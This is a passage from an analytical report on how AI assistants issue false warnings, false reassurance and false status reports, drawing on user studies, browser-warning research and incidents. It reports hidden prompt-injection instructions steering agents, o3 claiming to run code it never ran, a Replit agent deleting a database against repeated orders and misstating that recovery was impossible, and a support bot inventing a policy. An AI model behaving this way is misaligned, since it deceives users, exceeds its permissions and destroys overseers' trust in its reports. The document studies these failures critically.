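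| Setting | Harmful advice | Participants who trusted / distrusted the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 / 3 |
| Firewall | Open two ports to incoming traffic | 3 / 3 |
| Antivirus | Run several programs at once | 4 / 2 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 / 4 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off or set the longest delay | 1 / 5 |

Eight participants followed all the bad advice they received, and four followed some of it. Lit and colleagues also state that participants completed 16 of the 30 tasks using bad advice, but the participant counts imply at least 20, because the eight had two tasks each and the other four followed bad advice at least once each. By either count, participants followed the harmful chatbot's advice in more than half of the tasks.

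Participants followed the chatbot's advice even though they distrusted it more often than they trusted it, by 17 ratings to 11. One wrote "I have no experience with firewall configuration, so I followed the instructions", but had little confidence that the instructions were correct. Another complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then made a password from their pet's name and the name of someone they knew. Whether people say they trust an assistant is evidently a poor predictor of whether they will follow its advice.

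Participants resisted advice that contradicted what they already understood. Most could see why an unlocked screen is a risk in a home office, so most rejected the advice to turn off the lock. Running several antivirus programs sounded like sensible extra protection, and the people who objected had already learned elsewhere that it was a bad idea. People who heard the fake Wi-Fi message from Alexa had judged it similarly.

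Correct directions also made bad advice easier to accept. The harmful chatbot could still accurately describe where to find each Windows setting. One participant disagreed with its advice to disable the screen lock but rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than in the previous task, apparently because its directions to the settings page had worked. When directions failed, participants lost trust in the chatbot, sometimes unfairly. Another participant tried to apply correct firewall steps in the wrong program and concluded that the chatbot was useless. A bank customer may similarly assume that an assistant that correctly names the "Security" tab also has information about the session.

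The study is small, with each piece of bad advice reaching only about six people, and its design encouraged compliance. Participants had no internet access, and the written tasks told them to act on the chatbot's advice. One explained, "I trust it because I was told to use it". Skitka's students could have read the gauges, but these participants could check the advice only against their own knowledge. Some of what looks like automation bias here may be the ordinary behaviour of a new employee using the tool they were given. Employees do use company chatbots under such conditions, but a bank customer at home can open another page or phone the bank.

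### Three warnings about a compromised agent

Li and colleagues also tested whether warnings help people notice a compromised agent. Each participant worked through three of nine scenarios under one of three warnings. After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing.

| Warning | How it appeared | Attacks noticed |
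|---|---|---|
| Static notice | Once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | An icon and a short warning with every reply | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | A dialog that halted work at suspicious output until the user acknowledged it | 25.0% |

Even when an alert had stopped people at suspicious output, they reported something unusual in only a quarter of cases, and could describe what had gone wrong in fewer still. The rate of correct identification was 2.7 percent with the static notice and apparently 17.2 percent with the alert, although Li and colleagues do not label the second figure consistently.

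The alert helped more when the output was easier to check. In one scenario, a hidden instruction made the agent write "Universität" for "University" in a cover letter, an error anyone reading the letter can see. The alert raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 40 percent. In another, the agent added ten dollars to the price of a competing taxi service. A person would have had to work out the fare to catch that, and the alert raised the detection rate only from 7.9 to 15 percent. The session notice is easy to check if the customer knows that another page would show whether they are still signed in, and nearly impossible to check if they do not.

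The comparison between warnings is less reliable than it appears in the table. Li and colleagues describe randomly assigned groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but report their results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. Their overall rate of 14.1 percent is the average for the uneven groups. If those are the real sizes, the assignment did not work as described, and the groups may have differed in more than their warnings. The percentages also seem to be shares of tasks, not of people, because 85 of the 303 participants (28 percent) noticed an attack at some point, which is higher than the rate for any of the three warnings.

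No group worked without a warning, so the experiment cannot show whether the static notice did any good. It probably did little, since only 24 percent of people confirmed seeing it. One IT professional said they missed the risk alerts because they were concentrating on solving the problems. Another participant described checking only as far as seemed necessary: "I only checked the first few things if they matched". Both remarks roughly fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention.

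Technical knowledge did not appear to help participants notice attacks. IT professionals noticed three to four percentage points fewer attacks than other participants under every warning. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox", but they report no statistical test of the gap, and it is small enough to be chance. People who reported little trust in the agent's output noticed attacks far more often than the rest (23.2 versus 7.0 percent). But they rated their trust after the task, so noticing something odd may have lowered it.

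The paper's appendix describes all nine attacks, and none used a false system message. The agents recommended a malicious software package, inflated a depression score, leaked private details and slanted their advice. In the closest case, a hidden instruction made a web-search agent switch off its search tool and invent citations. Its answers implied that it had run searches when it had not, which is close to a false status report, but no participant had to judge a notice presented as coming from the system.

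### How a warning can raise trust

Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack often trusted the agents more afterwards. One said the alert had made them more aware of threats and "improved my overall sense of safety". Another, whom the system had just deceived, praised its "thoughtful safeguards".

Li and colleagues explain this as a preference for transparency, in which people take a warning as a sign of a well-made system. The inference is sensible in ordinary life, where a car with a seat-belt alarm probably comes from a manufacturer that cares about safety. It goes wrong when people treat the existence of a safeguard as evidence about the particular reply they are reading.

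Skitka's results suggest a second explanation. A warning system is an automated aid that monitors for problems, so people can make omission errors with it. Once they have seen the software raise alerts, they may assume that a reply without one has passed a check. The experiment did not test this directly, but that assumption would explain why trust rose among people who had missed something.

Li and colleagues are more optimistic. They note that people liked the version with the interrupting alert and argue that well-designed interruptions build lasting trust. But much of the goodwill came from people whom the alert had failed to protect. Participants who missed the attack despite the alert rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed it, 4.59 versus 3.96 out of five.

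An assistant could offer the same reassurance as a real security check without running one, by writing "Security check complete. No threats found" above a link or a request for a code. A customer who reads this has reason to feel protected and not look further.

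## How false warnings weaken true ones

A false warning can later harm even a customer who recognized it as false. Suppose a bank's AI assistant has twice written "Suspicious activity detected on your account" when nothing was wrong. The customer now has a good reason to ignore the third notice, even if it comes from the bank's fraud detector.

Most of the evidence on this comes from web browsers, which warn people before they open dangerous sites and can record what they do next.

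### From notice to action

A warning protects people only if they notice it, understand it, believe it, care enough to change their plans, and then do the safe thing.

Often, the first problem is that users don't read the warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an experiment with fake websites by Dhamija and colleagues. The last site triggered a browser warning, which 15 of the 22 participants dismissed without reading. Only one could later tell the researchers what it had been about.

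People who do read a warning may misunderstand it. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues studied the warning that browsers display when they cannot confirm that a connection is private, which means somebody could read or change what passes between the user and the site. SSL is the technology that encrypts the connection and checks the website's identity. They showed people the text of Chrome's warning and asked which was the risk of ignoring it while checking email, getting malware on their computer or having a hacker read their email. Only 37.7 percent correctly chose the hacker, when random guessing would have produced about 50 percent.

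Whether people believe a warning depends partly on what they already think of the site. Chrome users clicked through about a fifth of malware warnings on average, but *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) found that they consistently heeded warnings about sites they had never visited. People seem to treat a site's good record as evidence against the warning. This can mislead them, because a respectable site may load an infected advertisement. In an earlier study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, six interviewees thought it safe to ignore connection warnings on banking sites because banks have good security. But a well-run bank seldom misconfigures its site, so a warning there is more likely to mean an attack.

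Someone who believes a warning may still go ahead because a loan application is due today. What people do depends on the options they have, sometimes more than on what they understand.

### What people do about real browser warnings

Security experts used to doubt that users would heed warnings. Felten and McGraw joked that users would pick dancing pigs over security every time, and laboratory results seemed to support this view. For *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues first surveyed 409 people online about how they would respond to SSL warnings, and fewer than half said they would continue to the site. The researchers then watched 100 people look up information in a laboratory. On a bank's site, 90 percent of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through the warning, as did 55 percent of those using Firefox 3, whose warning had a more demanding design. On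 a library's site, the rates were 95 percent for Firefox 2, 100 percent for Internet Explorer 7 and 60 percent for Firefox 3.

Akhawe and Felt doubted that these results described ordinary browsing. In May and June 2013, they used the reporting software built into Firefox and Chrome to record how people responded to 25.4 million real warnings. They left out warnings that users could not bypass. The figures below are the percentages of warnings that users clicked through.

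| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most users turned back. Akhawe and Felt give two main reasons why the laboratory results were worse. Browsers had since replaced small dialog boxes with warnings that filled the page. Laboratories also encourage people to click through warnings. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the 2009 experiment, 46 percent of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In Schechter and colleagues' bank study, 53 percent of all participants clicked through an SSL warning, but only 36 percent of those using their own accounts did.

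The field study qualifies the old view but does not overturn it. Chrome's SSL warning did about as badly in the field as some warnings had in the laboratory. Everyone in the sample had also agreed to share data with the browser's maker. The Firefox SSL figure comes from only 10,976 warnings, all seen by users of pre-release versions.

Part of the gap between the two browsers comes from how often they repeated warnings. Firefox by default remembered a decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. A user who turned back from one faulty site but visited another nine times would see two warnings in Firefox and click through one, a rate of 50 percent. In Chrome, the same user would see ten and click through nine, a rate of 90 percent. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their connections failed, which removed the warnings that people were perhaps most likely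 to heed. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could explain up to 15 of the 37 points.

The accuracy of the warnings probably mattered too. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were true, but SSL warnings often appeared because a site's owner had set something up wrongly. Many people who clicked through an SSL warning were therefore right to do so, though Akhawe and Felt could not tell from the browser data which people those were. If a warning is usually false, a high click-through rate does not prove that people are careless.

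Felt and colleagues later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning. They cut the technical terms, made the button for going back bright blue, and hid the link for continuing behind one marked "Advanced". To find out which change mattered, they showed different combinations of these changes to randomly chosen users of pre-release versions, with more than 4,000 warnings in each group.

| Version | Users who turned back |
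|---|---|
| Old text, old layout | 30.9% |
| New text, old layout | 32.1% |
| New text, new layout | 58.3% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the layout. When Google released the new warning to everybody, the share of users who turned back rose from 37 to 62 percent and was still 61 percent several months later. Understanding improved much less. With the new text, 49.2 percent of people answered the email question correctly, still no better than chance.

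This is discouraging for warnings inside a chat, where the assistant can usually control only the wording. The comparison is not exact, because even the old SSL warning filled the page and stopped the user, which a sentence in a chat does not do. A genuine warning that the bank sends its customers only through the assistant lacks the features that seem to have worked best.

### How repetition wears a warning out

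Habituation means that people pay less attention to a message as it is repeated, whether or not the message is true. The brain compares what it sees with what it has seen before and spends less effort when the two match, much as people stop noticing a clock's ticking.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured the brain's response to repeated warnings in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing of a warning and kept falling with further viewings. The decline was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance from one viewing to the next.

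To test whether attention recovers overnight, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people once a day for five working days in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Each day the participants rated the severity of 40 warnings, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. They saw each warning four times. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half varied, with changes such as a red background or a jiggling motion. Attention partly recovered between days but still declined over the five days. On average, people's eyes rested on 9.1 points in a picture on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth.

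Looking at 260 pictures in a scanner is very different from using a phone, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. They set up an app store, told students that it belonged to someone else, and asked them to install and rank three apps every weekday. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students not to install any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging purchases to the user's credit card or deleting their photos. Every student had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting.

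The analysis covers 102 students, who saw between four and five permission warnings a day. At first they rejected 87 percent of the apps with dangerous permissions. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55 percent, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76 percent.

When the experiment ended, the students still understood the danger of the four permissions and rated their concern about them at 6 out of 7 on average. Yet by the end many of them were installing the apps anyway, so the warnings probably failed because the students weren't paying attention to them.

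Another explanation is that students had learned the warnings were false. The researchers had made sure the apps were safe, so ignoring a warning presumably did no harm. But this was equally true of both groups, which differed only in how their warnings looked, so the 21-point gap at the end probably reflects a difference in attention. The fall from 87 to 76 percent in the group with changing warnings could come from either cause, or from students getting tired of the task.

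### Harmless notices and rare alarms

An assistant's false warning may resemble many other messages without quite matching any genuine one, so it matters whether habituation spreads between messages that are only similar. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) with 600 people, who sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, participants had to dismiss a small box showing their score before they could continue. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, and others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 score boxes.

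One of the warnings, a request for access to the user's location, looked almost exactly like the score box. The odds of clicking through it were 2.6 times as high after the 14 boxes as at the start, a rise from about 25 to 46 percent of people. A request to install a browser add-on looked slightly less similar, and the increase was smaller and statistically weak. Two messages about opening or saving risky files looked quite different, and the odds of clicking through them did not change significantly.

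To rule out tiredness, Vance and colleagues showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People responded to the duck about as fast at the fifteenth position as at the first. But the researchers concede that participants may have become absorbed in the game or learned where to click.

*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, describes two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It concludes that habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings, perhaps even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Making warnings look different or require a different response reduced the effect.

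If that is right, a bank could not solve the problem just by teaching customers which notices are genuine. In a chat, the assistant's greetings, apologies and warnings all appear in the same bubbles, and a customer might have scrolled past a hundred of them before an important one arrives. The score boxes were truthful, so even an honest assistant could weaken its warnings by surrounding them with routine notices in the same style.

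Evidence suggests that habituation is not the only reason users ignore warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Reeder, Malkin, Egelman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just as they met real warnings. Users gave varied reasons for heeding or ignoring the warnings, and those reasons depended on the situation. The study did not find that any single failure, such as habituation, was dominant.

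People cannot easily report a process they are unaware of, so a survey may underestimate habituation. But the difference could also be real. Felt and colleagues' data suggest that most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month, which leaves little chance for habituation, whereas the students in the app-store experiment saw several permission warnings every day. A chat assistant would be more like the browser if it rarely gave warnings, and more like the app store if it added a caution to every second reply.

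### When ignoring a warning makes sense

False warnings also do damage at the stage of belief, and here even a perfectly attentive person would respond to them. Suppose that danger is present in a share p of banking sessions. The bank's detector issues a warning in a share h of the dangerous sessions, and in a share f of the safe ones. The chance that a given warning is true is then

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

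In this example, 1 percent of sessions are dangerous, and the detector warns in 90 percent of dangerous sessions and 5 percent of safe ones. Out of 10,000 sessions, 100 are dangerous, and 90 of those produce a warning. The other 9,900 are safe, but 495 of them produce a warning too. Only 90 of the 585 warnings, or 15.4 percent, are true.

Now suppose the assistant invents enough warnings to raise f to 10 percent. Suppose also that a customer who heeds a warning loses the equivalent of 10 in a phone call and half an hour, but avoids a loss of 100 if the danger is real. Heeding a warning is then worthwhile only if the warning has more than a 10 percent chance of being true.

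| Per 10,000 sessions | Detector alone | With invented warnings |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 90 | 90 |
| False warnings | 495 | 990 |
| Chance that a warning is true | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| Losses avoided by heeding every warning | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Cost of heeding every warning | 5,850 | 10,800 |
| Net benefit | 3,150 | −1,800 |

When only the detector issues warnings, a sensible customer heeds them. Once the assistant has added its own, the same customer does better to ignore them all, including the 90 true ones, so the detector no longer protects anyone even though it hasn't changed. Ignoring the warnings becomes the better choice when f reaches about 8.2 percent.

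The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on several assumptions. The most important is that customers cannot tell the detector's warnings from the assistant's. If they could, they would ignore the assistant and keep heeding the detector, whose warnings would still be true 15.4 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that heeding a true warning always prevents the loss, that customers know roughly how often warnings are true, and that the assistant invents warnings only in safe sessions. This last assumption hardly matters, because if the assistant issued its warnings at random across all sessions, a few would be true by chance, and the probability that a warning is true would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

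The stakes matter much more. If the danger were a loss of 1,000, heeding a warning would be worthwhile whenever it had more than a 1 percent chance of being true, and the invented warnings would not change the best decision. Heeding them would still waste 4,950 in phone calls and lost time. False warnings therefore do the most damage to true warnings that were only just worth heeding.

Real customers do not calculate any of this, though they seem to respond to the same considerations. In Felt and colleagues' survey, people thought a warning on a banking site was more likely to indicate an attack than one on a film site, which is roughly correct. Weinberger (2016) warns in *A Week to Remember* that a browser loses credibility when it repeats a warning that the user believes is false. Felt and colleagues worried that SSL warnings, which are often false, could make people trust the far more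 accurate malware warnings less, because people confuse the two. They gave only malware and phishing warnings a red background, partly to distinguish them from SSL warnings. An assistant that imitates a bank's fraud notices would create the same kind of confusion.

Disbelief and habituation need different remedies. A new colour or a jiggling box may regain the attention of a customer who has stopped noticing warnings, but a customer who has concluded that they are usually false will see the next one and dismiss it. That customer needs fewer false warnings, or a reliable way to tell which ones come from the detector.

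### Relying on silence

People act on a system's warnings, but they also relax when there are none. The students in Skitka's study, for example, missed events that the automated aid had not announced.

In the banking example, customers can reasonably rely on the absence of a warning. Of the 10,000 sessions, 100 are dangerous, and the detector misses 10 of them. It also gives no warning in 9,405 of the safe sessions. The chance of danger when there is no warning is therefore 10 in 9,415, or about 0.11 percent, compared with 1 percent across all sessions.

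Invented warnings hardly affect the chance of danger during silence, which is still about 0.11 percent when f is 10 percent. A customer who has sensibly stopped heeding the alarms could still take silence as a sign of safety.

A false "all clear" can make users underestimate danger. Suppose the customer asks the assistant whether a payment request is safe, and the assistant writes "Security check complete. No threats found" without running a check. It would have written the same words whether or not there was danger, so the chance of danger is still 1 percent. A customer who mistakes the message for a result from the detector will estimate that chance at 0.11 percent, about one-ninth of the correct figure.

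That error can change what the customer does. If phoning the payee takes time and trouble worth 0.5 and would prevent the loss of 100, the call is worth making at a 1 percent risk, when the expected loss is 1. But at 0.11 percent the expected loss is 0.11, and the call seems a waste.

Invented results also make the genuine messages less trustworthy. If the assistant runs the check in half of all sessions and invents the result in the other half, about 0.57 percent of sessions with an "all clear" will be dangerous, more than five times the rate when every check is real. Customers who knew this would have to trust every such message less.

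Customers learn to distrust false alarms far faster than false reassurance. Someone who heeds a false alarm will often discover that nothing was wrong, and after a few such alarms will trust them less. But customers are unlikely to find out that an "all clear" was false, because nothing bad happens 99 times in 100, and each uneventful payment makes the assistant look more reliable.

### Letting a language model write the warning

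People wrote the browser warnings in these experiments, and programs displayed them under fixed conditions. Felt and colleagues could not make a warning brief, simple and specific at once, because the same few sentences had to serve every user and every site. They suggested tailoring the warning to the user's situation but did not try it. Having a language model write the warning might help, because it could name the payee, the amount and the reason for suspicion, and then answer the customer's questions.

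Their experiment also gives reason to expect modest gains, since only about one more user in a hundred turned back when the old layout carried new text. Varying the wording each time may not reduce habituation much either. The changing warnings that held people's attention varied in colour, symbols and movement, which are much easier to notice than a new phrase in the same grey bubble.

The greater risk is a higher f, because a model that controls when warnings appear can issue one when no detector has fired. If the false warning also names the customer's real payee and the exact amount, it will be more convincing than a generic one and harder for the customer to recognise as a repeat of last week's false alarm.

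The safest design would let the detector decide whether to warn the user and use the model only to explain the warning. Even then, an experiment on such warnings would need to include safe sessions as well as dangerous ones, and to follow the same people for weeks. If participants saw only true warnings, f would be zero, and a model that led users to ignore the fraud detector could still score very well.

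## How assistants give false reports about their own systems

An assistant can give a false status report even when nobody is attacking it and its operator wants it to be accurate.

### Why a model reports what it cannot see

Models learn from text that includes many error messages, server logs and transcripts of programmers typing commands. In those transcripts, a command's output almost always comes right after the command. A model that has learned this pattern can write realistic output for a command that no computer ran.

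The host application normally prevents a model from inventing a tool's results. When a model has a tool, such as a program that looks up an account balance, it writes a request in a fixed format and stops. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and starts the model again. If the tool is missing, no program picks up the request, and the model may write the result itself. Earlier Claude models often wrote both the request and the answer when the tool was missing, as if a database had responded, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found.)

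Reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit of inventing results. A grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader cannot tell whether any code ran, an invented result that looks right scores as well as a real one. It probably also scores better than an admission that the model has no tool for running code.

Suppose a fabricated report earns 1 point when the grader accepts it and costs L points when the grader catches it, which happens with probability c. An honest admission of failure earns r points. Fabrication then earns more on average when

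(1 − c) − cL > r, or c < (1 − r) / (1 + L)

Suppose an undetected fabrication earns 1 point and an honest admission earns 0.2. With no penalty for fabrication, fabricating scores higher on average unless the grader catches at least 80 percent of fabrications. If a caught fabrication loses 1 point, the grader needs to catch only 40 percent, and if honesty also earns 0.5, only 25 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but a developer with a mediocre grader can still weaken the incentive to fabricate by penalizing fabrication and rewarding honesty more.

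Some evidence suggests that models fabricate knowingly. Halstead and Westover gave OpenAI's o3-mini tasks beyond its abilities, such as working out by hand exactly what a piece of code would return. O3-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they report that this reasoning frequently revealed an intention to deceive. They suspect the cause is a training method that teaches OpenAI's models to reason about written rules, but they also propose other explanations and experiments to distinguish between them.

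Reward cannot explain every false report. A model earns no reward for claiming that it spent the afternoon reading a file, because users are not happier when they have had to wait. A person given the same task could often say this truthfully, so the claim looks more like an imitation of how people describe their work.

False status reports differ in what they are about, and therefore in what could expose them.

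| False report | Example in a bank's chat | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented error | "Your session has expired." | The server's record of the session |
| Action claimed but not done | "I've cancelled the payment." | The payment's current status |
| Invented tool result | "Your balance is £412.60," with no lookup | The value the lookup returned, if there was one |
| False statement about undoing | "This transfer cannot be recalled." | The bank's documentation and the state of the transfer |
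| Invented company rule | "Each account works on one device only." | The bank's published terms |

### The laptop that did not exist

Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies the behaviour of AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 shortly before its release. The lab reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025) that o3 often claimed to have done things it could not do. When a tester asked for a large random prime number, o3 gave a number and claimed to have used code to generate and test it. The number was not prime, and o3 had no tool for running code in this setting. When challenged, it blamed a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer.

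In these conversations, the model claims to have done something and invents the result. The testers caught this because they knew which tools the model had, checked its answers and kept asking questions. An ordinary user would have had more trouble, because the version of o3 in ChatGPT could run code. The same model could write "I ran this in Python" in two products, and the sentence might be true in only one of them.

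Transluce suggested several causes, including rewarding models for plausible answers and one cause specific to reasoning models. The software discarded o3's reasoning after each reply, so when a user asked how the model had found a number, its input no longer contained the real method. The model could only guess, and if it based its guess on what a programmer would have done, it would say it had run code. Asking an assistant how it did something is therefore a weak way to check whether it did.

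When OpenAI tested o3 on questions about people, it made more claims overall than its predecessor o1, so it produced more accurate claims and more false ones. Those questions did not involve tools, but a model that offers more detail about its own work will have more chances to be wrong about it.

### A database that could be restored

On Replit, people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was nine days into building an app there. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told it to change nothing, eleven times in capital letters.

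The agent gave Lemkin a false report about whether the database could be restored. According to SaaStr's first-hand account, it told him he could not roll the database back to an earlier version and claimed to have "destroyed all database versions". Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* reports that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway. In a post of 19 July, preserved in the AI Incident Database, he wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fast Company's version, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with recovering the data. The two accounts may be compatible, since the rollback was Replit's own feature.

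SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks. That is enough to explain the agent's mistaken claim, which SaaStr describes as deception. An agent that has just deleted a database and has no information about backups is likely to write that the data is gone, because such stories usually continue that way. The correct answer was easy to find in Replit's quick-start guide, which, according to The Stack, described the rollback as covering database changes. Lemkin did not publish his full prompts, so outsiders cannot check what other information the agent had.

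The agent also wrote a much-quoted confession that it had "panicked instead of thinking". *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes the agent as having "admitted" this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but there is no comparable evidence that the agent panicked. The confession is another status report from the same agent, and a language model would be expected to produce the kind of explanation that would suit a frightened employee.

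California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated the assistant's claim to Lemkin that the changes could not be rolled back, then quoted Masad on Replit's backups and "one-click restore".

Lemkin later told Nolan that if he had known more about how AI behaves, he would have challenged the agent and found out that it was wrong. He lost little by believing it because he tried the rollback soon afterwards, but someone else might have spent weeks rebuilding the records by hand. It could be worse if an assistant wrongly says that an action can be undone. A bank customer who reads "You can cancel this transfer later" may approve a payment they would otherwise have checked, and find out it can't be cancelled only when it is too late to recover the money.

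### The login rule at Cursor

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, found that signing in on one computer signed them out on another. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users who asked about this received an email from "Sam", an AI support bot, saying that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new policy. eWeek quotes the email as saying that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature".

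Customers believed the email and complained on Reddit and Hacker News, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) reports that the company issued a correction three hours later. Michael Truell, a cofounder, wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy." Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* gives his fuller explanation, that a bug in how Cursor managed sessions was logging out people on slow connections. Truell also apologised, refunded the user who had complained, and said the company now labelled AI replies to support emails.

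However, on Cursor's own forum, a reply written on the company's behalf in the thread *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices* says that "you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time". It adds that the company wants to support people who own several machines, and attributes the logouts to unintended side effects of recent changes. Earlier in the thread, somebody had told users not to use several devices at once, and several users were already complaining about a rule or policy. Replies to v-machine, in *macOs with virtualized Fedora*, give similar advice and warn that the system may flag simultaneous use as misuse.

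The bot's rule was false but close to guidance that users were getting elsewhere. Guidance on the forum was that users could use several machines, one at a time, while the bot said that each subscription covered only one device and called this a security feature. Whether the bot distorted the real guidance or arrived at something similar by chance is unclear from the public record. A customer who searched the forum to check the email could easily have found posts that seemed to confirm it.

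The email also gave a reason for a fault that customers could see for themselves, which made it more believable. But the reason was wrong, and customers needed the real one to know what to do. They should report a bug and wait for a repair, but they have to accept a policy or leave. One forum user kept investigating and traced the problem to two versions of the program in which a single login opened more than ten sessions and pushed out the earlier ones, which agrees well with Truell's explanation.

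"Sam" wrote like a person. Ars Technica quotes a Hacker News user who thought giving an unlabelled bot a human name was clearly meant to deceive. Customers could believe the email because they assumed a staff member would know the company's rules.

None of these three cases is a clear example of an invented error. Such errors may be harder to document because real ones can be just as baffling. Goldman quotes another Cursor customer, Melanie Warrick, who kept getting an error message telling her to "try again in a few minutes". The error never cleared, support repeated the same reply, and she stopped using Cursor's agent. A persistent real error and an invented one would have looked much the same to her.

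### Asking an assistant where to sign in

A customer who believes a false session notice may next ask the assistant for the bank's login page. Researchers at Netcraft, a security company that sells the detection and removal of phishing sites, asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the websites of 50 brands (Rashid, 2025, *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*). They worded the requests as ordinary users would, for example by saying they had lost a bookmark.

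The answers contained 131 different hostnames, such as login.example.com, from 97 domains, such as example.com. Of these domains, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, so 34 percent were wrong. Rashid also applies this percentage to the hostnames, but the breakdown is by domain.

The figures count each domain once, however often it came up, so they do not support Rashid's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand does not own. If a model gave a bank's correct address nine times and a wrong one once, half of the domains it gave would be wrong, but only a tenth of its answers. The share of users at risk could be well below a third.

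Whatever the exact share, anyone can register an unclaimed domain that assistants suggest, put a copy of the bank's login page on it and wait for assistants to send customers there. Netcraft found that regional banks and credit unions fared worse than global brands, probably because models have seen less text about them. Netcraft has a commercial interest in the problem, and the models it tested are now old, but customers of small banks have good reason to use a saved bookmark or the address on their card.

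### How often current models fabricate

Anthropic has tested its models with prompts that call for a tool the model does not have. The table below shows the percentage of those prompts on which the model fabricated something instead of acknowledging that the tool was missing. The first three figures come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, and the last from a press report, *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Both sources give the percentage of prompts without fabrication, so each figure in the table is 100 minus the published one.

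| Model | Fabricated when a tool was missing |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.5% |

The improvement was large and recent. Opus 4.6 did worse than the model it replaced, but Mythos Preview was better at noticing when a prompt lacked material, such as an attachment the user forgot to include, and fabricated on only 6.2 percent of such prompts.

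False accounts of finished work have also become rarer. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a software agency's reading of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that those models wrote dishonest summaries of their coding work 4.6 percent of the time. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, was 65.2 percent. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

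Stronger models still make unsupported reports even when they could check them. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's findings from 886 real sessions in which its staff worked with Mythos 5. The model's recurring problems included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

Not every newer model improves in every respect. In September 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure" than its other recent models, because it more often went along with system prompts that asked it to say things it knew were false. A model that rarely invents a session timeout by itself might still announce a false one when an operator instructs it to.

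A developer ran these tests on its own models, using prompts designed to create the conditions for fabrication. How often the models fabricate results in everyday use depends on how often those conditions arise. Suppose a tool is missing in 100 of 10,000 requests and works perfectly in the rest. Users would receive 74 fabricated results at the Opus 4.6 rate and about 10 or 11 at the Opus 4.7 rate.

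Research on automation bias suggests that people may check less as fabrications become rarer. But if users caught half of the 74, the remaining 37 would still outnumber all the fabrications Opus 4.7 would produce. The improvement is therefore real, although each remaining fabrication is more likely to go unnoticed. Low rates in a test also need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions about the company's alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

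### When an assistant has grounds to report an error

An assistant can properly report an error when its input contains evidence of one. The best evidence is a tool's return value, meaning the data that a program sends back when it finishes or fails. Even then, the assistant has to keep its report within what the value establishes. For a payment, the possibilities include these:

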